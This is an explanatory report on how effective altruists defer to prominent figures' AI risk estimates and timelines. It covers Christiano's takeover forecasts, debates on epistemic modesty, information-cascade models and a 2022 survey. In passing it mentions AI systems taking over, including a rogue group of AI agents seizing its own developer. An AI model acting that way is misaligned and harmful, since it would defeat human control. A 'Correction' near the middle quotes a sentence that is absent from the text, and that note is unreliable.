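# Deference to leaders' AI risk estimates among effective altruists

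## What deferring on AI risk means, and whom effective altruists defer to

Effective altruism is a roughly fifteen-year-old movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them have concluded that preventing a catastrophe from advanced AI is among the best ways to do so.

That conclusion rests partly on numbers that few people can work out for themselves. These include AI risk estimates, which give the probability that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and AI timelines, which estimate when AI will reach some high level of ability. A doctor wondering whether to retrain as an AI safety researcher needs at least a rough version of each, and effective altruists in that position often take theirs from a few prominent researchers, writers and funders. This report calls these people leaders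 because others most often adopt their estimates, whether or not they hold any formal office.

One of them is Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center. He previously led work at OpenAI on making AI systems do what people intend, and helped invent the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). By takeover he meant AI systems that pursue goals and run things the way humans do now, so that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as one citizen facing the US military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) gives that definition and reports that he put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. A week later, in an interview, he put the danger at "more like a 10%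 risk than a 1% risk over the next year" (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but said he spoke as a private citizen. He also thinks AI companies should stop improving their training algorithms until their security is better, a view he admitted is not widely held (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

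Suppose a student who has read one book about effective altruism hears all this. She could adopt Christiano's coin-flip estimate, raise her own estimate partway toward his, or set his aside and go through the arguments herself. Going through the arguments might take months and might well leave her with a worse estimate than his.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, publicly took the middle course the day after the interview appeared. He was already shortening his timelines, and he wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) that the interview led him to shorten them further. He gave Christiano's words "considerable weight" because of Christiano's standing and qualifications, then went through the argument itself: poor security at the companies, AI systems improving their successors, and a rogue group of AI agents taking over its own developer. It is hard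 for outsiders to tell how much of the shift came from Christiano's reputation and how much from the argument, and it may not be much easier for Häggström himself.

### What counts as deferring

Deference means adopting someone's view, or moving toward it, because they hold it rather than because of their reasons. The topic page *Epistemic deference* on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, defines it in nearly the same way and adds that a person can defer while finding the other person's reasons unpersuasive. The student defers if she raises her estimate because of who Paul Christiano is, but not if she raises it because she read his case and found it convincing.

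Even this leaves some ambiguity. A commenter on the forum pointed out that people use "defer" to mean adopting another person's probability, moving toward it, or treating it as evidence that the claim is true. These can lead to different conclusions. Someone who already put the chance of takeover at 70% and then adopted Christiano's 50% would become less worried, although Christiano was trying to warn people about the risk.

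In *Deferring* (2022), Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who has written about how effective altruists form beliefs, separates epistemic deferring from deferring to authority. Epistemic deferring is going along with someone because you think they know better, as when you take a doctor's word. Deferring to authority is going along because you're formally or socially expected to, as when you help in a friend's kitchen and cut the carrots the way your friend likes them.

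The two kinds of deference are easy to confuse. A boss often knows more than a new employee, so an assumption the employee accepted to get work done can become a belief without anyone noticing. Status has a similar effect. Senior people enjoy hearing that juniors have reached the same view independently, since it looks like a sign of good judgment, so juniors have a reason to present a borrowed view as their own. As a remedy, Cotton-Barratt wants effective altruists to defer to authority more, and to do so openly, when a project needs coordination. Groups that refuse to say "follow the plan even if you disagree with it" tend to pressure people to share the beliefs behind the plan, which he thinks coordinates them less well and does more damage to their thinking.

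Only epistemic deferring could make anyone's estimate more accurate, and even there people tend to conflate whether a particular student would get closer to the truth by copying Christiano with whether effective altruists as a group would do so if most of them copied him. The answers can differ. A commenter on the forum recalled more than a dozen people saying in 2018 that AI was about to pass a particular threshold. Asked why, they said that smart people they trusted thought so. The commenter talked to a couple of those trusted people, who had heard it from other smart people, who had heard it from Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later, so everyone in the chain did well by deferring. But anyone who counted the dozen opinions as separate judgments badly overestimated how much evidence there was, and if Hassabis had been wrong,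 they would all have been wrong too.

According to one reply to Cotton-Barratt's essay, deferring is fairly harmless as long as nobody defers to you in turn. On that view, a donor making a decision should use all available testimony, while an expert whom others copy should be very reluctant to move toward other experts' views.

### Do effective altruists defer too much?

In *Deference Culture in EA*, Joey Savoie (2022) traces the origins of deference among effective altruists to GiveWell, which evaluates charities full time on the theory that the job is too hard for ordinary donors. People who come to effective altruism through GiveWell have already learned that deferring to specialists can save more lives.

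Savoie, who co-founded a charity incubator, thinks people should defer less as they learn more, and illustrates this with two hypothetical donors. John has read one book, has a settled career and gives a tenth of his income to GiveWell's recommended charities. Savoie considers this the ideal choice. Sally has spent several hundred hours on effective altruist material, works for an effective altruist organization and knows of funding opportunities that most others have missed. She spends several dozen hours investigating a couple of them, but still gives her money to the movement's central funds because she assumes full-time grantmakers know better. Savoie considers this a real loss, because people like Sally are the ones who could notice what the grantmakers overlook.

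Savoie's examples concern charity more than AI, and a commenter argued that the case for deferring weakens as questions get more speculative. Specialists know much more than a student about an established science, but their advantage may be small on long-range predictions.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster to whom others defer, said that effective altruists did not seem to him to defer more than the graduate students and law students he had known, though they seemed more willing to say when they did. Another commenter replied that effective altruists should be judged against the standards their movement claims for itself, and Kokotajlo agreed. He added that he would like to see less deference at the margin, and that deference on AI timelines had particularly frustrated him.

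Stefan Schubert took the opposite side, arguing that people in general put far too much weight on their own beliefs and that effective altruists have moved away from that default, but not far enough. He thought that when you weigh up the effects of an action, your own opinion should usually count about the same as anyone else's. Savoie partly accepted this for people equally well placed to judge, but objected to using hours of thought to measure who is well placed, since organizations hire people who already share their outlook. Nobody in the exchange had figures on how much people defer, and they were comparing impressions of the people they knew.

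### Keeping two numbers

Effective altruists have a partial remedy for the problem of the dozen voices, which is to keep two separate estimates. Suppose Nadia studies the arguments about whether AI will be able to do most jobs by 2035 and puts the probability at 0.8. Then she learns that Tom, who is as careful and well informed as she is, put it at 0.4. She can't think of a reason to trust her judgment over his, so she averages the two estimates to get 0.6. The 0.8 is her independent impression, what she would believe based only on her own assessment of the arguments. The 0.6 is her all-things-considered belief, which also takes into account what others believe.

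(Splitting the difference is not always correct. Another of the comments on Savoie's post makes the point with Bayes's rule. Suppose two people start at even odds and then see entirely separate evidence, which takes one of them to 0.8 and the other to 0.7. The odds are 4 to 1 and 7 to 3. Multiplied together they give 28 to 3, or about 0.9, so each should move up on hearing from the other, where an average would pull the first one down.)

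Now a third person, Priya, asks them both. If each gives an all-things-considered belief, and Tom has also split the difference, Priya hears 0.6 twice and concludes that two people looked into it and agree, when their own impressions differ. If Nadia gives her blended 0.6 while Tom gives his raw 0.4, Priya averages the two and gets 0.5. Tom's judgment then counts three times as much as Nadia's, because it reached Priya both directly and through Nadia. If both had given their impressions, Priya would have heard 0.8 and 0.4 and seen the disagreement. After enough rounds of this, a group can end up in an information cascade, in which people copy earlier opinions and stop adding evidence of their own.

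The forum's entry *Independent impression* traces the term to a 2008 discussion on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, where a reader complained that there was no word for the opinion people hold before they factor in everyone else's. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, suggested "independent impression". People rarely used the term until about 2017, when Gregory Lewis drew the same distinction under other names in an essay defending epistemic modesty, the view that your own impression should count for no more than that of any equally reliable person.

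Michael Aird's short post *Independent impressions* (2021) turned the distinction into something like a norm. To avoid information cascades, Aird asked people to track the two beliefs separately, to feel comfortable reporting their impression even when experts disagree with it, and to say which of the two they are reporting. In his own example, his impression was that an unrecoverable dystopia might well be more likely than extinction. Few people who had thought hard about such risks seemed to agree, so he held the view more weakly when choosing what to work on, but he kept mentioning it.

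A commenter thought that people should act on their impressions as well as report them. If everyone did, careers in the movement would be distributed roughly as opinions are, whereas if everyone acted on the same blended belief, too many might focus on the most popular scenario. Aird objected that someone who thinks one problem matters most may be far better suited to working on another, and that not everyone can form a well-informed impression on every question relevant to their career.

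Other readers doubted that anyone can keep the two numbers separate for long. This seems to be the more serious difficulty, since the norm works only if the reported impression is independent.

 Nadia's 0.8 may already contain a good deal of what her friends think.

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Sam Clarke (2022) guessed that only a small fraction of the people who quoted AI timelines had formed their own impression of them, and that everyone was treating everyone else's timelines as independent when they all came from "the same (e.g.) ten people". This would make people too confident in their timelines and lead groups of friends to converge for no good reason. Clarke asked people to say whom they were deferring to, and how. They could say "I just use Ajeya Cotra's date because she seems to have thought about it most", or admit that they didn't know whom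 to trust.

One person replied that if someone gives you technical reasons why AI is a certain number of years away, you may think the reasons persuaded you when they only gave you an excuse to trust the speaker. You also hear only the reasons the speaker chose to share.

The norm is still in use. In a more recent forum thread about how wide AI timelines should be, a commenter gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. The commenter explained in a footnote that these figures were close to their view before deferring, which they chose to report to avoid deference cascades. Deferring made their range a bit wider and their median somewhat later. They acknowledged that their views before and after deferring were hard to separate, because their thinking had grown out of conversations with many other people.

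### The 2022 survey

Clarke also tried to find out who the ten people were. In October 2022, at Kokotajlo's suggestion, he asked users of the EA Forum and LessWrong, a site with many of the same readers, to name the three people they deferred to most on AI timelines, in order. Anyone could answer, and 91 people did. They could name themselves if they relied on an inside view, meaning their own worked-out model of the question.

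Clarke (2023) reported in *Deference on AI timelines* that "myself" and Ajeya Cotra each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* ranks the inside view ("myself") first and Cotra second. Next came Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, each with at least about twice as many mentions as anyone below them. When Clarke gave three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, the order changed slightly but the broad picture stayed the same.

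Cotra owed her position largely to one document. In 2020 Open Philanthropy, a large effective altruist foundation where she worked, asked her for a report on when human-level AI would arrive, as *Biological Anchors* recounts. (Its headline date, in the 2050s, "no longer seems plausible", according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*.)

Clarke grouped Cotra, her report, Karnofsky and Christiano into a single cluster because their views depended on similar assumptions or arguments. A respondent who listed all three people might therefore have drawn on something closer to one line of reasoning than three.

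Clarke had expected less variety among the names, though he suspected that some of the less popular choices were deferring to the popular ones. Metaculus, a site that pools its users' forecasts, got less weight than he expected, as did surveys of AI researchers. He was content with both results, partly because many of the surveyed researchers gave inconsistent answers and forecasting isn't their job. He also came to think that one person could shift the community's beliefs by talking to enough people about timelines.

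Clarke was also surprised by how many people named themselves, and this result is the hardest to interpret. Respondents could give up to three answers, so someone could put "myself" first and Cotra second, and a high count for the inside view doesn't mean that most people weren't deferring. Clarke wondered whether people with inside views had been keener to respond, because having one is cool. A commenter added that anonymity wouldn't remove the temptation to claim an inside view, because people dislike admitting even to themselves that they have no view of their own, and proposed retitling the results "Who do people claim to defer to?" Looking back, one respondent thought that any "inside view" they had claimed was mostly confusion, intuition and beliefs picked up from the people around them, including Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates, which had reached them indirectly.

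That testimony suggests the survey understates deference, though we can't tell by how much from one recollection. Clarke warned that respondents may have differed in what they counted as deferring rather than thinking for themselves, that the sample was probably unrepresentative, and that a ranking of names is little guide to how much weight each person's views get. The survey also covered only timelines, so it would not show if someone took a timeline from Cotra and a probability of catastrophe from Yudkowsky, as some might.

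No survey from 2024 to 2026 appears to have asked effective altruists again whom they trust on AI. The best available list of leaders therefore dates from the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and there is no count of how many people changed their estimates when Christiano spoke in Toronto.

*Correction: under "Keeping two numbers", the sentence beginning "This looks to me-free observers" contains a slip. It should read: "This is the more serious difficulty, since the norm works only if the reported impression really is independent."*

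## When copying an estimate helps one person and harms the group

Gregory Lewis, who researches catastrophic biological risks, argued in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) that nearly everyone should defer more on nearly everything. Under his strong form of epistemic modesty, you should give your own view no more weight than that of any epistemic peer, meaning someone about as well informed and reliable on the question as you are. When other people know much more than you do, you should give your own view almost no weight.

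### Lewis's case for modesty

Lewis's argument for splitting the difference, as Nadia did with Tom, starts with two peers, Adam and Beatrice, who disagree about whether a tree is an oak. After they have told each other everything they know, Adam still puts the probability at 0.8 and Beatrice at 0.4. A third person, Oliver, knows nothing about trees but knows that the two are equally reliable. He has no reason to favor either, so his best guess is 0.6. If the pair argued over ten thousand trees, Oliver would make smaller errors by splitting the difference each time than by always siding with one of them.

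Adam knows everything Oliver knows. He has also seen the leaves that persuaded him, but Beatrice saw the same leaves and wasn't persuaded. His being Adam rather than Beatrice is no evidence about the tree, so he should say 0.6 too.

Adam does better by setting his reasons aside because, according to Lewis, the 0.8 already reflects them. If Adam moved to 0.6 and then raised his estimate slightly because the leaves look like oak leaves, he would be counting the leaves as evidence twice.

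The case for using other people's estimates gets stronger with more people. Lewis compares a person's opinion to a reading from a bad thermometer, because averaging several readings partly cancels their errors. If the errors are independent, the typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of readings, so averaging ten people's guesses cuts it to about a third of one person's, and averaging a hundred cuts it to a tenth. This is why the average guess at the number of sweets in a jar beats nearly all the guessers. If some people's estimates are much more accurate than one's own, it makes sense to rely on those.

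Lewis advises finding the people most likely to know, believing what they agree on, and holding no answer confidently if they are split. Anyone who wants to overrule them has to answer "How are you better?" Showing that economists have ideological biases isn't enough, because amateurs probably have the same biases and know less economics. Lewis suggests that people who think they have found a decisive point the experts missed should estimate how the experts would respond to it, and preferably tell them.

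None of this justifies deferring to effective altruism's leaders. Lewis complained that the movement preached independence from outside experts while showing "fawning obeisance" to a few of its own thought leaders. A student who followed his advice would consider the range of opinion among everyone well placed to judge the risk of AI takeover, including Paul Christiano, rather than simply adopting Christiano's estimate.

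### Who counts as a peer

Lewis admits that his view seems to undermine itself. Most epistemologists and most of his cleverest friends reject views like his, so a modest person should apparently defer to them and stop being modest. He offers a few partial replies. The critics may mean only that people are entitled to keep their views, not that they'd be more accurate if they did. Many theories of how to handle uncertainty, including milder forms of modesty, also run into problems when applied to themselves. Until someone solves that problem, he proposes to be modest about everything except modesty. A theory with this awkward exception can still give good advice on other questions. But Lewis is trusting his own reading of the arguments for modesty over that of most experts, and it isn't clear why he shouldn't do the same on other questions.

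Choosing the peers causes more trouble. One of Lewis's critics on the EA Forum imagined consulting Geoff and Hilda, who seem equally reliable on medicine, about whether sleeping pills work. Geoff then gives a homeopathic argument. Nobody objects if you leave known homeopaths off your list of medical experts in advance, so it would be odd if you had to keep Geoff on it because his homeopathy came out only when he talked about sleeping pills. Yet if you drop him, you have judged the arguments on the very question you were supposed to defer on. (The critic granted that a protectionist could dismiss every trade economist this way, but blamed the protectionist's bad reasoning rather than the permission to reason.)

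Lewis gives another example that supports the same point. If someone in the early 1940s had asked whether vastly more powerful explosives were possible, explosives experts would have said no and the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have said yes. To pick the right experts, you had to know that it was a physics question. Lewis suggests shortcuts such as checking whether one group changes its mind after talking to the other. He accepts that choosing between groups of experts can be so close to studying the subject itself that strong modesty no longer works well.

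AI risk looks like one of these cases. Machine learning researchers know how to build the systems, but that doesn't make them good at forecasting where the technology will be in ten years. Forecasters are good at prediction but don't know how to build the systems. The writers effective altruists read have often thought longest about catastrophe, and many took up the subject because it already worried them. The student's choice of group could easily change her estimate more than averaging within a group would, and Oliver's argument doesn't help her choose.

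The thermometer argument also works only if the errors are independent. If any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of a hundred opinions is only about as accurate as the average of two independent ones.

### Yudkowsky's case against it

Eliezer Yudkowsky published *Inadequate Equilibria*, a book against modesty, in the same year. In its first chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, he proposes judging experts by what would happen to someone who noticed that the experts were wrong.

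Anyone who could predict a large company's stock price next month better than the market would get rich, and their trades would correct the price. Thousands of well-paid people are looking for such errors, so if you think you've found one, you have reason to doubt yourself. Those incentives were missing at the Bank of Japan, which Yudkowsky thought was creating far too little money and costing the country trillions of dollars. Its governors earned no bonus for getting this right, and an outsider who knew better had no way to profit or to change the policy. An error could therefore last for years, and a layman who read good economics blogs might be able to see it.

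He reasons similarly about his own field. Before 2015, hardly any academics worked on making advanced AI safe. A modest observer might have inferred from this that there was no useful work to do, but the inference is only as strong as the academics' reasons to look for such work.

His other main example is his wife's severe winter depression, which the usual small lightbox hadn't helped. He found no published trial of using much more light, so he spent about $600 on 130 LED bulbs and hung them around the house. Her symptoms mostly went away the first winter and partly the second. This was one patient with no control, but at that price he hardly needed to settle whether he knew better than the doctors before trying it.

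The Japanese example has held up less well. Yudkowsky wrote that the economy had been shrinking until the bank began creating money on a huge scale in 2013, and that it then grew by 2.3%. Matthew Barnett checked the official figures in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* (2023) and found that output had not been falling before 2013, except during the global recession, and that the trend didn't visibly change afterwards. Barnett didn't strongly dispute the economics behind Yudkowsky's advice, but we can no longer tell whether the book's main example of an outsider beating the experts really is one. It was never purely a case of an outsider against experts, since Yudkowsky himself notes that Nobel laureates had made the same criticism.

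Lewis replied in a forum discussion that the immodest position requires experts to fail fairly often in this way and outsiders to be able to tell when they do. Bad incentives support the first claim much more than the second. A drug company wants to sell its drug whether or not it works, but a working drug is easier to sell, so even a badly motivated expert may beat an intelligent amateur. The contrarians Lewis had watched were right more often than chance but wrong more often than not, so he thought their ideas were worth investigating but not yet worth believing. Whether Yudkowsky does better depends partly on his forecasting record. Lewis did count AI as the one big win for Yudkowsky's circle, which makes his essay harder to use against them on that subject.

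Yudkowsky's best argument against modesty is that most people believe in God, so a modest atheist should apparently move a long way toward belief, and one who refuses is trusting his own judgment. Lewis does move a little, putting the probability that God exists at about 0.1. He discounts the majority because believers mostly got their belief from each other. That's a reasonable answer, but he can only give it by examining how other people formed their beliefs.

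Later in the book, Yudkowsky says he suspects that modesty appeals to people who are afraid of failing in public, and to people who feel an urge to put down anyone aiming above their status. "Who are you to think you know better?" can then pass for a point about evidence. He acknowledges that this can't refute modesty, since people can hold a true view for bad reasons. A reader who favored modesty objected that confidence is usually rewarded more than modesty, because job interviewers and investors like it. Both could be right about different people, but neither observation helps Adam decide what to say about the tree.

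### Cascades

Copying an estimate can make Adam more accurate but harm anyone who listens to him.

Economists showed in 1992 how copying others can help one person and harm the group, in Abhijit Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* and in Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades*. Strictly, someone is in an information cascade when their best choice is the same whatever their own evidence shows, so later people can't learn anything about that evidence from the choice.

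A later survey, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), gives a simple example. People decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person gets a private hint that is right with probability *p* and sees earlier people's choices but not their hints. Ann follows her hint and adopts. If Bob's hint is also favorable, he adopts too. If it's unfavorable, the two hints cancel and he tosses a coin. If both have adopted, Carol knows that Ann's hint was favorable and that Bob's probably was, so she adopts even if her own hint is unfavorable. Everyone after her is in the same position and does the same.

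If each hint is right with probability *p*, the chance that the crowd ends up making the right choice is *p*(*p* + 1) / [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)], or about 75% when *p* is 70%. A thousand people acting in sequence are therefore barely more reliable than one person alone, although their combined hints would make the answer almost certain.

A slightly better-informed leader can make a group less accurate. Suppose everyone knows that Ann's hint is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%. Bob now copies Ann whatever his own hint shows, and so does everyone after him, so the crowd is right 71% of the time, down from 75% if Ann's hint were no better than the others'. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention an old remedy from the high court of ancient Israel, where the most junior judges voted first. They also show that an overconfident Bob, who always follows his own hint, improves the choices of those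 who come after him. This counts in favor of people like Yudkowsky even if Lewis is right about their accuracy. Lewis accepts something close to this, since a field in which everybody deferred would never discover anything.

Strict cascades mostly require coarse choices, such as whether to adopt or reject something. If people announce exact probabilities, each announcement moves at least slightly with the speaker's evidence, and later people can learn from it. In Banerjee's model, though, people can choose any number and still herd, because only the exactly right number earns a reward. The choice of whether to change careers is coarse enough for a cascade, but AI timelines and risk estimates usually aren't, so they need a less strict model.

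### A hundred people guessing in turn

A commenter on Lewis's essay proposed one. People estimate a quantity, such as the weight of a cow, one after another. The first reports what they observed. Everyone after that announces a blend:

guess = *D* × (average of earlier guesses) + (1 − *D*) × (own observation)

Here *D* is how much people defer. Suppose that observations are independent, unbiased and have a variance of 1, where variance is the average squared error, so smaller is better. Write *a* for 1 − *D*. The variance of the group's average after *n* guesses is then

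*v*(*n*) = (1 − *a*/*n*)² *v*(*n* − 1) + (*a*/*n*)², with *v*(1) = 1.

With *D* = 0.8 and a hundred people, the average has a variance of about 0.19, which is as good as about five independent guesses. If everyone had reported only what they observed, the variance would have been 0.01. The first person's observation makes up about 43% of the final average, because everyone after them relied on it directly or indirectly. Adding people improves the average very slowly. Ten thousand people deferring at the same rate are as good as about 33 independent guesses.

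Deferring to the average makes each person's guess more accurate, but the average becomes less accurate because everyone defers. The hundredth person's guess has a variance of about 0.16, compared with 1 if they had used only their own observation. If they alone deferred at 84% instead of 80%, the variance would be very slightly lower. If everyone had deferred at 70%, it would have been about 0.13, but no one person could make that happen.

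The conflict goes away if people keep two numbers, announcing their independent impression and acting on a blend.

| What people do | Variance of the announced average | Variance of the estimate the last person acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Announce and act on a blend (*D* = 0.8) | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Announce and act on their own observation | 0.01 | 1 |
| Announce their observation, act on the average of all of them | 0.01 | 0.01 |

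This model is only an illustration, since real people defer at different rates and their observations overlap. It also assumes that nobody corrects for other people's deferring. A listener who saw the guesses in order and knew *D* could subtract the borrowed part of each one and recover every observation. Much of the harm therefore comes from not knowing who has deferred to whom, which is a good reason for people to say when they have deferred and to whom.

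The effect of deference also depends on who defers to whom. Suppose that ten specialists report their own observations and ninety newcomers adopt the specialists' average. Everyone's estimate then has a variance of 0.1, lower than in the group where all hundred deferred to each other, and the newcomers do no harm because nobody includes their guesses in the average. This is a decent defense of the student who copies a leader. It fails if the specialists also copy one another, or if somebody treats the newcomers' agreement as further evidence that the specialists are right.

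### When insiders may trust their own group

Effective altruists worry more about AI than most people do, and they usually justify this by saying that other people haven't studied the arguments. Philip Trammell's *Ingroup Deference* explains why that justification isn't enough.

Trammell starts from Robert Aumann's 1976 proof that two people can't knowingly disagree if they have the same prior, both update perfectly on evidence, and all of this is common knowledge between them. A prior is the probability someone would assign before seeing any evidence. Hearing the other's probability is enough to move each person, even without learning the evidence behind it.

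Yudkowsky and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Zuckerberg has spent much less time on the arguments, but he isn't worried even though he knows Yudkowsky has spent decades on them. He must think Yudkowsky started from a strange prior or reasons badly, and he may be right. Yudkowsky's worry is evidence of danger and Zuckerberg's lack of worry is evidence against it, and both count for more the more of an expert you take Yudkowsky to be. Similarly, Sikh scholars presumably know the arguments about Sikhism better than anyone, but they should still learn something from how many people never felt the need to look at those arguments.

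An insider may know how the group came by its belief. Trammell gives an example of why this matters. Half of a population are sceptics, who start with a probability of 1/3 for some event, and half are enthusiasts, who start with 1/2. A researcher looks into it. Everyone knows there was a 1 in 10 chance that her research would justify adding 1/6 to her probability, a 1 in 10 chance that it would justify subtracting 1/6, and an 8 in 10 chance that it would turn up nothing useful. Afterwards she announces a probability of 1/2.

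An outsider can't tell whether the leader is a sceptic who found something or an enthusiast who didn't, and the second is eight times as likely. A finding would raise his estimate by 1/6, but the chance that she made one is only 1/9, so he raises it by 1/54. A sceptical outsider ends up at 19/54, about 35%, and an enthusiastic one at 28/54, about 52%.

An insider who knows that she began as a sceptic can add the full 1/6 to his own estimate, which takes him to 1/2 if he was a sceptic and 2/3 if he was an enthusiast. Even if he has no idea which prior is sensible, he can be confident that 1/2 isn't too high. But if he knows that she was an enthusiast all along, he learns nothing from her announcement. A sceptic who knows this stays at 1/3, below the outsiders, who raised their estimates because she might have found something.

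So insiders should move toward their group's unusual belief if research did more to produce it than outsiders would guess, and away from it if the group was unusual from the start. On AI risk, Trammell would give effective altruists' estimates only slightly more weight than other people's, because many of them were worried before there was much research, and newcomers who found the worry crazy tended to leave. He would give their views significantly more weight on whether AI will cause explosive economic growth, where he thinks more of them began with ordinary views and changed their minds after studying it. On polyamory, he would give their views less weight than other people's, because he sees no sign that they have thought about it harder than anyone else.

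One commenter objected that effective altruists may deserve extra trust because of their temperament, even where they did no research, since they have always been open to possibilities that sound like science fiction and many of those have recently come true. Trammell replied that outsiders can see this record too, so insiders need some reason to think outsiders are misreading it. He applies the same standard to his own rule. If large investors could easily find out why some people expect explosive growth, and they still don't expect it, insiders should doubt that they know something the investors don't.

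The rule also depends on insiders correctly remembering how they formed their beliefs. At least one respondent to the 2022 survey later decided that a view they thought they had worked out themselves had mostly come from friends. Knowing that research changed the group's views also doesn't help much unless you know how many people did the research and how many copied them.

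## How reliable the people deferred to have been

Whether to defer to Yudkowsky or Christiano depends partly on how often they have been right. Yudkowsky has the longest record. In spring 2022 he published an essay in which he put humanity's chance of surviving advanced AI at close to zero and suggested that people aim to "die with dignity". The essay contained few new arguments but frightened many readers. Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, suspected that it would have had much less effect if anyone else had written it.

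In June 2022, Garfinkel reviewed Yudkowsky's earlier predictions in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*. He wanted people to read Yudkowsky's arguments, but to give his risk estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has spent a long time on the subject. Garfinkel himself put the chance of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage.

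### Yudkowsky's predictions

In 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology to arrive suddenly, no later than 2010, and to wipe out humanity by default. He thought only a superintelligent AI could prevent this. As Garfinkel understands it, that belief was a large part of the reason for founding what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which at first set out to build such an AI itself. In 2001 the team guessed that it would succeed between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The team also began a new programming language, Flare, and promised that it would solve problems no other language realistically could. Neither the nanotechnology nor the AI had arrived by the end of 2010.

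By 2008 Yudkowsky was worried about AI itself. In a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he described a small team in a basement finding a few deep insights and writing an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. The AI would then quickly outstrip everyone. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and data. AI companies have since relied on enormous amounts of both, which supports Hanson's view. But Hanson had also praised Cyc, an AI project that now looks like a dead end.

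Garfinkel's other main example depends more on judgment. Yudkowsky recalls putting the chance of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s. Garfinkel thinks the arguments available then had gaps too large to justify that. They usually started from the premise that AI would become overwhelmingly powerful very suddenly, and many researchers have since moved away from it. He wasn't saying that 50% was wrong, only that Yudkowsky hadn't yet given good enough reasons for it. (He also criticized Yudkowsky's use of theorems about rational choice, but later said he might drop that example.)

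Yudkowsky's more recent views are harder to score. He considers "naming particular years to be a cognitively harmful sort of activity", so he gives few dates that anyone could check.

### What a list of misses can show

Yudkowsky predicted in 1999 that a new technology would soon kill everyone. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought citing that prediction was like digging up somebody's high-school essays, and he was confident he could write a more damning post than Garfinkel's about any other central figure in effective altruism. Yudkowsky's website tells readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. Garfinkel rejected the comparison to high-school essays because few twenty-year-olds decide that a new technology is about to kill everyone and then spend years of their career trying to stop it. He also thought the prediction looked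 a lot like the one Yudkowsky now makes about AI.

Habryka's objection to how Garfinkel selected his examples was stronger. Garfinkel had said from the start that they were cherry-picked, but he only explained afterwards how he had picked them. Some years earlier, he had read a lot of old material and formed the impression that a dramatic, confident belief had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career. He then wrote down the examples that came to mind. He didn't try to count Yudkowsky's predictions, and five misses would be terrible out of six but superb out of a hundred. His list does show that Yudkowsky has been confident and wrong about this kind of question before.

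It is hard to agree on what counts as a failed prediction. Habryka thought Hanson had done worse than Yudkowsky in their 2008 debate, and cited Christiano in support. He then corrected himself, because Christiano thought Hanson had done better on whether progress would be sudden and confined to one project. Garfinkel also relied on Christiano to judge how far to trust Yudkowsky, and pointed readers to Christiano's review of which of Yudkowsky's other claims had held up.

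Garfinkel later conceded that he hadn't supported his overall thesis well enough. Yudkowsky has probably thought about AI risk for longer than anyone else and came up with many of the arguments, and both are good reasons to listen to him. Garfinkel had assumed, without doing much to show it, that Yudkowsky's bad predictions at least cancel out these reasons. He still held that being early is different from being reliable, since the first person to take the covid lab-leak theory seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it's true.

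### Correcting for overconfidence

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thought Garfinkel was judging people by the wrong standard. He argued that most people with clean records have them because they never made any big claims, and that in a new field "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but proposed correcting for that, for instance by assuming that Yudkowsky is twice as confident in his main claims as he should be, and then giving the corrected worldview a lot of weight. He thought people who notice the right considerations are much rarer than people with sensible probabilities.

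Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that this suits someone looking for research ideas better than someone who has to make a decision now. Suppose a funder is choosing between work on AI and work on pandemics that could end humanity. Shah had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom from AI at 99.99%. At that figure, preventing the pandemic matters only in the one case in ten thousand where AI doesn't kill everyone, so pandemic work loses nearly all its value. At Shah's own figure of below 50%, it keeps more than half.

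Ngo answered that the funder can't adopt Yudkowsky's doom estimate without considering his other views. Yudkowsky also seems to think that money can do very little about AI, so his views as a whole don't clearly favor moving the budget to it. Ngo would rather give each worldview a share of the resources and use that share according to it. Shah thought this was reasonable but pointed out that the sizes of the shares then matter a great deal, since cutting one from 0.5 to 0.3 moves a fifth of the budget.

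A foundation can split its budget like this, but a student choosing a career mostly can't, and she also needs the number itself. Garfinkel told Ngo that effective altruists had already agreed to take AI risk seriously and needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was 5% or 99%. The answer depends nearly entirely on how much the estimate is corrected. Halving 99.99% gives about 50%, which removes almost all of the ten-thousandfold discount in Shah's example, but Yudkowsky's old predictions don't show whether to divide by two or by twenty.

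### Who was too slow and who too fast

Timelines are easier to check than risk estimates. Cotra's 2020 report centered its forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, on the 2050s. By 2022, when effective altruists named her more often than anyone else as a person they deferred to, she had moved her estimate to 2040.

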